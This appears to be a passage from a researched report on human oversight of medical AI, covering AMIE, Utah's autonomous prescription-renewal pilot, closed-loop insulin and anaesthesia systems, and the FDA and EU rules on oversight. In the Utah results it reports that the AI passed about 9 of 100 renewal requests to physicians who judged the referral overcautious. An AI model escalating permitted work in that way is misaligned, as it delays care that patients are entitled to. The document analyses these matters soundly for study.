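The actor study provides some direct evidence, because graders compared AMIE's notes before and after the physicians edited them. The edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and worsened it in 13. A split that uneven among 17 cases would arise by chance about one time in 20. The same physicians improved the diagnosis more often when they edited notes from human interviewers, in 12 cases for notes written by early-career physicians and 10 for notes written by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

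Part of the contrast is to be expected, because AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so an edit had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. The reviewers also shortened AMIE's long notes, often by cutting the reasons for the diagnosis, and the graders may have preferred the fuller version. Vedadi and colleagues add that the reviewers had no training for the task.

Even so, the result casts some doubt on the expectation that a physician's review makes a good plan safer. It agrees with the test of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez describes, in which GPT-4 alone scored well above physicians who could consult it. The reviewers' changes to AMIE's proposed tests generally made the plan worse, while their changes to the follow-up arrangements made it better.

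### Reasons to keep the signature

A physician may know that the patient can't afford the drug, lives alone or always plays down her pain. The clinicians' more practical plans in Boston suggest that this knowledge matters, but it helps only if the reviewer has it. The reviewers in the actor study had never met the patient, couldn't contact her directly, and worked from the same interview as AMIE, so they could offer little more than a second opinion on the same facts. If sign-off is meant to supply missing context, the draft should go to the patient's own doctor or to someone who will examine her.

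Responsibility is a reason to require a physician's sign-off regardless of how accurate the physician's review is. Vedadi and colleagues designed guardrailed AMIE so that a licensed professional would remain accountable for the decision. This gives the patient someone to question and the physician a reason to care whether the plan is right. But signing can also shift the blame to a person who had little chance of spotting the mistake. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, where physicians are responsible whether they follow a harmful recommendation or ignore a helpful one. A physician in that position may change a sound plan to protect herself.

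A physician's review may also catch rare failures. An accuracy of 83% doesn't show how dangerous the other 17% of answers are, and a physician who could not have made the diagnosis herself may still notice a dose ten times too high. In one case AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Anyone who compared the note with the transcript could have caught this. Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected such invented or misremembered facts, so they did better than the physicians who missed two thirds of the planted errors in drafted replies.

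The evidence favours a narrower review than the one in the actor study. The physician would check the note against the transcript, look for signs of danger and add what she knows about the patient, but she would change the diagnosis only if she could name something that the AI had missed. This would need testing, since a physician told to leave sound diagnoses alone might also leave a wrong one. It would also have to be worth the physician's time. A review takes about 60% as long as a full consultation, so three reviews take almost as much of a physician's time as two full consultations.

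Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose clinic tested AMIE. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, according to EconoTimes. This should show whether the AI still outperforms physicians with real patients. To find out what sign-off adds, researchers would also need to have physicians review the AI's plans, then compare the plans before and after review with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

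## Prescription renewals in Utah, from physician approval to AI alone

Guardrailed AMIE always needs a physician's sign-off, but Utah may drop that requirement for an AI that renews prescriptions. The AI, made by the company Doctronic, interviews patients who want more of a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew the prescription. A physician approves each renewal during the trial stage, but if the results are good enough, the AI will send renewals to pharmacies by itself.

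Only licensed professionals may prescribe, so Utah had to set aside some of its rules. It used a "regulatory sandbox", which lets the state relax rules for one company for a limited time and study the results. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The state announced the programme in January 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy calls it the first in the country to authorise autonomous AI renewals.

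### What the AI may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

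A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. The AI approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

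The AI must refer a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

### Removing the reviewer in stages

| Phase | Cases, under the signed agreement | Physician review | Level of initiative |
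|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI acts, human confirms |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy | AI acts, human can veto, if the review comes in time; otherwise AI acts alone |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | AI acts alone |

The level of human initiative in phase 2 depends on how quickly the physician reads the case. If she reads it before the patient collects the drug, she can still cancel the order. If she reads it a week later, she can only stop the tablets the patient has not yet taken. The agreement sets no deadline for this review. In phase 3, a pharmacist still dispenses the drug and may query the order, but no clinician has to review the decision to renew.

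The state has since made phase 1 longer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each group of medications now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the AI can send renewals for all the listed drugs to pharmacies without a physician's approval.

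The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate. The state did set minimums for Legion Health, which runs a later renewal pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

### What 250 cases without an error can prove

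Suppose physicians review *n* renewals and find nothing wrong. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

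| Reviewed cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong renewals per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase 1 as signed) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2 as signed) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the AI handled 250 cases without an error, that would therefore be good evidence that it errs in fewer than one case in 20, but it could not show that dangerous mistakes are rare. A single error among the 250 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.9%.

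The bound also applies only to the mix of cases that physicians reviewed. Under the original rule, 192 drugs could have qualified for the next stage after reviews of 250 patients, little more than one patient per drug on average. Counting by group is an improvement, but drugs in the same group can still differ a lot in risk. The group that prevents blood clots includes both low-risk aspirin and apixaban, which can cause serious bleeding. If only 30 of the 250 reviewed prescriptions were for apixaban and physicians found no problems, the upper bound for that drug would still be about 10%.

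The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they noticed only a third, as in the experiment with planted errors in patient messages, the bound after 250 clean cases would be 3.6% instead of 1.2%.

Checks in phase 3 are much weaker. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong. A random review of 5% has about a 60% chance of including none of the 10, and a review of 10% about a 35% chance. Regular sampling would eventually reveal a steady error rate of 1%, but it could easily miss a rare, serious fault or a problem that lasts only a few weeks.

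### Results from the first five months

The state published results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second physician then reviewed those remaining cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

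| What happened | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this was right | 19 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this was overcautious | 9 |

Physicians disagreed with some of the renewals, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply directly. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, because a physician may want a recent blood test for a patient who turns out to be fine. In an analysis for the state, Doctronic used a published risk scale and rated disagreements from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. Still, about 3% of the recommended renewals were accepted by neither physician, and in phase 3 those renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

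The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favour. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. Second physicians might have objected to some of the renewals that the first ones accepted, but they did not check those. Even 97% is below the mark set for Legion, though the two programmes may not measure agreement in the same way.

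In slides for its medical board, the State of Utah says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a good reason not to expect 100% agreement, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and the reviewing physician could agree and both be wrong.

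The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare notes, but the state has started an independent evaluation. At launch, Doctronic claimed that its AI matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but that figure is even weaker evidence about renewals. It appears to come from a study described in the agreement, which covered 500 urgent-care visits and was co-written by the company's two founders.

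Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many cases it escalated unnecessarily. This would spare some patients a wait. But physicians would have tested the more cautious version, and their results may not hold for one that approves more, so the count of reviewed cases should restart after such a change.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most benefit measures were due in later phases.

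The lack of incidents is only mildly reassuring. Doctronic must report any harm it knows about from a renewal, but a patient who is hospitalized may never tell the company. Physicians were also approving every renewal, so the record reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians.

### The missing medical record

Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed, but may not show that a doctor has since told the patient to stop one. The Office acknowledges in its memorandum that a hospital may have stopped a drug while the old prescription still looks active, as in the blood-pressure example at the start. It also accepts that full records are most useful in treating chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose.

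The Office considered allowing a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. It decided against this, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and some would lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline them.

The Office's main defence is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. Delay is also dangerous, and the memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If the usual alternative is a hurried approval or a patient running out of medicine, the AI's interview could well be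 safer.

The pilot can't settle that, because it compares the AI with reviewing physicians and has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way or go without. The Office says there is limited data on how carefully clinics review renewals.

The Office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. This is hard to square with the list, which includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum says kidney tests are relevant. The memorandum goes on to propose extra safeguards for several listed drugs:

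- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding before each refill and pass any positive answer to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and regular physician visits.
- For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.
- The AI could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids by itself.
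- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list.

The Office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine, because members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several of the listed drugs.

### Responsibility for a wrong renewal

Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals, as long as the company follows the agreement's terms. Patients keep all their legal remedies, so an injured patient can still sue.

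In its own terms of service, however, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in its prescribing pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure against it or cover the cost themselves.

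Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even in the later phases. The Office says this physician approves each one either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. A physician who only approves a protocol in advance doesn't review the individual case, so the AI would still be acting alone. The agreement protects physicians from discipline if they served only as the named prescriber. A pharmacist or patient who sees the name can't tell whether the physician read the case.

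Doctronic must send the state a monthly report showing how many renewals were approved and denied, how many of each group physicians reviewed and how often they agreed, any complaints, and a random sample of cases. A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end. Either the Office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, called for the programme's immediate suspension. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board said it had learned of the programme only after its launch. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

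The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the programme and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, said the company was following the process as designed, according to News From The States.

The state's answer covers phase 1 but not the main worry, which is what happens once physicians stop approving renewals. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself establish safety, and asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also backed a suspension.

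TechTarget describes two further criticisms. Michelle Mello of Stanford University found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, and warned that once a system is accepted, a company could greatly expand it without the same scrutiny. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania called for a licensing framework for AI, with common standards for deciding when it is ready to practise.

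According to its minutes, the Utah Medical Board (2026) unanimously ratified its letter in May, after the state pointed out that the board should have acted in a public meeting. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). In August the programme was still in phase 1. Its first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the Office says the programme will not continue without a decision to renew it. It is unclear whether the Office has extended the programme or whether any group of drugs has reached phase 2.

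### Other pilots and a federal bill

Utah has approved more pilots. Those from Legion Health and August AI also renew prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI goes further because it is allowed to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams. Expect Fitness offers assessments and physical therapy exercises.

No other state appears to have authorised AI renewals, but some could do so through programmes for relaxing rules, like Utah's. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes, and that Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

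A bill in Congress from January 2025, before Utah's programme, would allow an AI with government authorisation to qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs (the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, H.R. 238). Unlike the Utah agreement, which covers one company and a fixed list of drugs, the bill would create a general legal status for AI prescribers.

### What prescribers think

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. Few supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, as the table shows.

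| Type of prescription | Patients without complex conditions | Patients with complex conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low-risk or high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

The Utah programme resembles the survey's most popular option, which fewer than one in four clinicians supported. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, so the percentages may not hold nationally. Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain the opposition, since 86% used AI at work. The survey also didn't describe a staged programme like Utah's, where sign-off ends only after months of full review. Such a programme might have won more support.

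About two thirds of respondents said they would not permit AI prescribing unless the AI stopped and called a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold. This safeguard works only if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. Doctronic's AI must refer complex or conflicting cases, but the agreement doesn't require the company to show that its AI can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

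## Insulin pumps and anaesthesia systems that adjust doses themselves

Many people with type 1 diabetes already wear a closed-loop system that changes their insulin dose every few minutes without anyone approving the changes. Diabetes is the field where acting without approval is best established, and it accounts for about two thirds of the registered trials of systems that act this way. Under Utah's plan for prescription renewals, by contrast, physicians review hundreds of renewals before the AI may send any without approval.

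People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin raises their blood glucose and can cause ketoacidosis, while too much lowers it (hypoglycaemia) and can make them lose consciousness. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

### From a sensor reading to a dose

An automated system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a control algorithm. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes the basic cycle, which covers the first four steps below:

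1. The sensor measures glucose and sends the reading to the algorithm.
2. The algorithm predicts the glucose level, usually 30 to 60 minutes ahead.
3. It raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin to bring the prediction closer to a target, commonly every five minutes.
4. If glucose is too high, it can add a correction dose. Fixed rules limit how often it may do this and at what glucose level.
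5. If the pump detects a fault, such as a blocked tube, it sounds an alarm and may stop delivery.
6. If the automation fails, the pump returns to a background rate that the user has set in advance, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*.

Suppose a sleeping patient's glucose is 130 mg/dL at 2:00 and falling by 1.5 mg/dL every minute. A straight-line prediction for 2:30 is 130 − (1.5 × 30) = 85. If her target is 110, the algorithm cuts the insulin. If the 2:05 reading shows that the fall has slowed, the algorithm restores some of the insulin.

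Nobody can take back insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the software acts alone on each dose. The patient can still veto the course of treatment by pausing the pump or eating sugar, but only while she is awake and paying attention.

### What people still decide

Patients and their clinicians choose the settings. The MiniMed 780G, for example, offers glucose targets of 100, 110 and 120 mg/dL, plus a temporary exercise target of 150 mg/dL that turns off automatic corrections (*Metabolic and Hormonal Responses to Isomaltulose Ingestion*). CamAPS FX has an "Ease-off" mode that delivers less insulin and a "Boost" mode that responds up to about 35% more strongly to high glucose (*The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*).

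Patients also have to tell most systems how much carbohydrate they are about to eat, though the iLet Bionic Pancreas needs only a rough description of the meal. Food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so an algorithm that responds only after the sensor shows a rise is too late. These systems are called "hybrid" because the software handles the background insulin while the patient reports meals.

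Approving each dose would be unworkable. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 changes a day. If a clinician spent ten seconds on each, one patient would take 48 minutes a day, and ten patients would fill an eight-hour shift. A patient who approved her own doses would have to wake up 96 times in eight hours of sleep. Late approvals would be of little use because the doses would be based on old glucose readings. The realistic alternative to automatic adjustment is a preset flow that the patient adjusts a few times a day.

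### Time in range, and the rarer emergencies

In trials, automated insulin delivery kept glucose in range for longer. Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes*, combined 46 randomised trials with 4,113 participants. Time in range was 19.7 percentage points higher with hybrid systems than with ordinary pump therapy, and 24.1 points higher with advanced hybrid systems. They rated the certainty of both results as moderate. They also found signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, and industry had supported most of the trials to some degree.

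Part of that gain may come from the sensor, since ordinary pump therapy doesn't require one. A fairer test of the automation is to compare it with a sensor and a pump that the patient adjusts by hand. Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues made this comparison in *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (2025), using the records of 13,922 people aged 2 to 20, mostly followed for between 1 and 2.5 years.

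| Outcome | Closed loop | Pump and sensor, adjusted by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 64% | 52% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, per 100 patient-years | 5.59 | 6.63 (difference not significant) |
| Hypoglycaemic coma, per 100 patient-years | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis, per 100 patient-years | 1.74 | 0.96 |

The closed loop kept patients' glucose in range for nearly three more hours a day. It was also associated with about one fewer coma per 345 patient-years and one more case of ketoacidosis per 130. The patients were not randomised, so differences between the groups may explain some of this, although the researchers adjusted for several. Ketoacidosis increased most in patients with poor long-term glucose control (5.25 cases per 100 patient-years, against 1.53). Some of them may have relied on the device to make up for missed meal doses, but the study can't establish the cause.

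Randomised trials provide little evidence about these emergencies because few participants have them. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) reports very few cases of severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis in 37 trials. Adults using the systems had their glucose in the target range for an average of 70.8% of the time. It was out of range for about seven hours a day, but too low for only about half an hour of that.

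The systems also seem to work in type 2 diabetes, where the body still makes some insulin. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) found a 22-percentage-point gain in time in range across 10 trials, though with only 786 participants in total.

### Faults in the sensor, the software and the pump

FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* concerns Abbott sensors that gave falsely low readings. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The notice describes wrong decisions by users, such as skipping insulin, and does not mention automated dosing. But an algorithm that received the same readings would also hold back insulin, and would do so again five minutes later. A closed loop relies on the next reading to correct a poor dose, so it can't correct for a sensor that is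 consistently wrong.

The software can also misinterpret accurate readings. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect that appeared when the pump lost contact with its sensor while glucose was high. The software filled the gap with a wrong trend and could then give too much or too little insulin. The manufacturer, Tandem, told users to turn off the automation and rely on their preset rates. The FDA (2025) reported a second recall that year for a defect that could trigger an unexpected correction dose.

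The most recent recall covers some Tandem Mobi pumps with a safeguard that falsely detects blockages. The pumps then stop delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). An injury rate can't be calculated without the number of people using the pumps.

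When such a pump raises a false alarm, it switches from acting alone to waiting for a human, who may be asleep. Unlike many machines, it can't safely stay stopped, because a person with type 1 diabetes can't go long without insulin. Returning to the preset rate is a better fallback for software faults if that rate still suits the patient. A patient who has relied on the automation for a year may have had little reason to check the rate.

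### Closed-loop anaesthesia

During an operation, an anaesthetist adjusts the flow of a drug such as propofol to keep the patient unconscious without making the anaesthesia too deep. Closed-loop systems make these adjustments using the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from brain activity. Lower scores mean deeper anaesthesia, and the usual target is between 40 and 60. If an anaesthetist stays with the patient and can take over, the level is "AI acts, human can veto".

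*Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Closed-loop control increased the time close to the target score by 17.6% compared with manual control. Patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and no more time too lightly anaesthetised, and they could have their breathing tubes removed sooner. In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial with 120 children, the score was in the right range 79.9% of the time with the closed loop and 73.6% with manual control.

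These are good results, but the main outcome is the number the controller was built to regulate. They are weaker evidence about what matters to patients, such as confusion after surgery or memories of the operation.

Trial NCT07132151 would test an algorithm that adjusts the sedative ciprofol during surgical abortions, using vital signs and the depth of sedation. The algorithm is based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Experienced anaesthetists would control the drug in the comparison group. *Reinforcement Learned Automated Anesthesia Systems During Painless Abortion (AAS-PA)*, the registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 167 women aged 18 to 45 who are healthy or have only mild illness.

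The trial has no posted results. In May 2026, the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting, although the planned start was September 2025 (*Reinforcement Learned Automated Anesthesia Systems During Painless Abortion*). The sponsor last updated the record in August 2025, so the trial may have begun since. A similar trial by the same company, in 164 adults having an endoscopy, is listed as recruiting, with a start date of May 2025 (*Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*).

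If half of the 167 women received the AI's dosing and none came to serious harm, there would still be considerable doubt about safety, because the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 3.6%, by the same 3/*n* rule as for the Utah renewals. It is also unclear from the registry entry whether an anaesthetist would watch the AI's patients and be able to step in, so we can't tell whether the AI would act alone.

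Reinforcement learning systems can also work with less independence than this. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) studied closed-loop control in human volunteers. In a newer trial, *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia*, a reinforcement learning system only displays recommended doses, and the anaesthetist decides what to give.

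### Whether these controllers are AI

One objection to using insulin pumps as an example is that many of them run on conventional control engineering, much like a thermostat or a car's cruise control. A traditional method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which in its basic form follows one equation:

change in dose rate = *ae* + *b*∫*e* d*t* + *c* d*e*/d*t*

Here *e* is measured glucose minus the target. The integral adds up past values of *e*, so the dose keeps rising if glucose stays high. The last term, the derivative, depends on how fast *e* is changing, so the dose drops sooner if glucose is falling quickly. Engineers choose the constants *a*, *b* and *c*. Many insulin systems instead use model predictive control, which simulates how glucose would respond to different dosing plans, gives the first dose of the best one, and recalculates at the next reading. Neither method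 has to learn from data, though some products adapt to the user.

A definition of AI that leaves out these controllers would exclude most of the known examples of AI changing treatment without approval. But what counts as AI has kept changing. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that followed handwritten rules and was then at the forefront of AI. The level of initiative is also the same under either definition, because a sleeping patient can't approve a dose at 3 a.m., whether an equation or a neural network chose it.

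The objection matters more for judging safety. Engineers can work out in advance how a short equation will respond to a given reading, which is much harder for a large learned model. Insulin pumps' record is therefore good evidence that automatic dosing can work, but not that a learned model would do it as safely.

### Conditions for acting without approval

Insulin delivery and anaesthesia share several features that make it reasonable to let software act without a person approving each step. Rokach stresses the stable signal, but the size of each dose change and the limits on it also matter. Diagnosis and prescription renewal lack most of these features.

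| Condition | Insulin delivery | Anaesthesia | Diagnosis | Prescription renewal in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Glucose level | Bispectral index, an indirect measure | No signal shows whether the diagnosis is right | Only for some drugs, and the AI doesn't monitor it |
| Fast feedback | Minutes, except at meals | Seconds to minutes | Days to years | Often weeks or months |
| Small steps that later steps can offset | A few minutes of insulin | A small change in flow | Rarely; a cleared scan gets no second look | No; 30 to 90 days of tablets |
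| Hard limits | Rules on correction doses | A maximum flow can be set | Limits on which cases the AI may take | A fixed drug list and no dose changes |

The software in all four can be slightly wrong most of the time and still treat the patient well. If it gives too little insulin at 2:00, it can see this from the reading at 2:05 or 2:30 and give more. An AI that clears a mammogram has to be right the first time, because a missed cancer may not be found for two years. Its developers therefore have to establish its accuracy beforehand, and the hospital has to keep checking samples of its results.

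Renewals have the firmest limits of the four, but the other conditions are largely missing. A renewal commits the patient for 90 days, long enough for an insulin pump to make about 26,000 adjustments, and the AI asks how she is doing only when she requests the next renewal.

Treatment for high blood pressure could come closer to meeting the conditions. A patient could measure her blood pressure at home every day, and software could make small dose changes within limits her doctor set. But a closed loop protects her only from harm that shows up in the readings it uses. If the tablets were damaging her kidneys, as in the earlier example, her blood pressure could look perfect while the software kept renewing the prescription.

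## What the law requires of human oversight

An insulin pump that sets its own doses is a medical device, and its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it in the United States. Software that only recommends a treatment to a doctor may need no permission, which gives American manufacturers a reason to leave the action to the doctor. European law regulates most software of both kinds, but some of its rules also depend on whether a person really took part in the decision.

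### The American exemption for clinical decision support

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, explains the four criteria. Software is not a medical device if its maker intends it to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor.
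2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

The last criterion matters most for oversight. Suppose a program recommends a different blood-pressure drug. If it shows the kidney test and the guideline behind the advice, the doctor can check whether the test is recent and the guideline fits her patient. If it shows only the name of the drug, she can accept or reject the advice but can't review it. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and that the software flag missing or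 unexpected data.

This test applies to the software rather than the doctor. The manufacturer has to make review possible, but the program does not become a device if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it.

The level of initiative only partly decides which software gets the exemption. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram is a device even if a radiologist makes every decision, because it analyses an image. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device. But the FDA is willing to leave some software that produces finished drafts unregulated. Its examples include a program that writes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment and one that summarises a radiologist's findings for the report, provided that a professional reviews, revises and finalises the result. Both are close to "AI acts, human confirms". American device law therefore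 does not firmly distinguish between a suggestion and a draft.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance for clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Critics had complained that the previous guidance, from 2022, added conditions that aren't in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

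The main change is that the FDA will not enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency still thinks that a specific output, rather than a list of options, fails the third criterion. For example, a program may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The law has not changed, so the FDA could reverse this policy. The manufacturer also decides, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate.

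The FDA also moved its main limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a professional in a hurry probably won't have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can fall outside the device rules, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours can't. The National Law Review points out that the FDA could regard many healthcare settings as time-critical.

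Under the fourth criterion, the agency now considers the level of automation as well as time pressure. Its reason is automation bias, which it says includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The green ticks in Nairobi carried this risk.

Under a smaller change, routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not count as a "pattern", but readings from a continuous glucose monitor do.

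### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
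- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state

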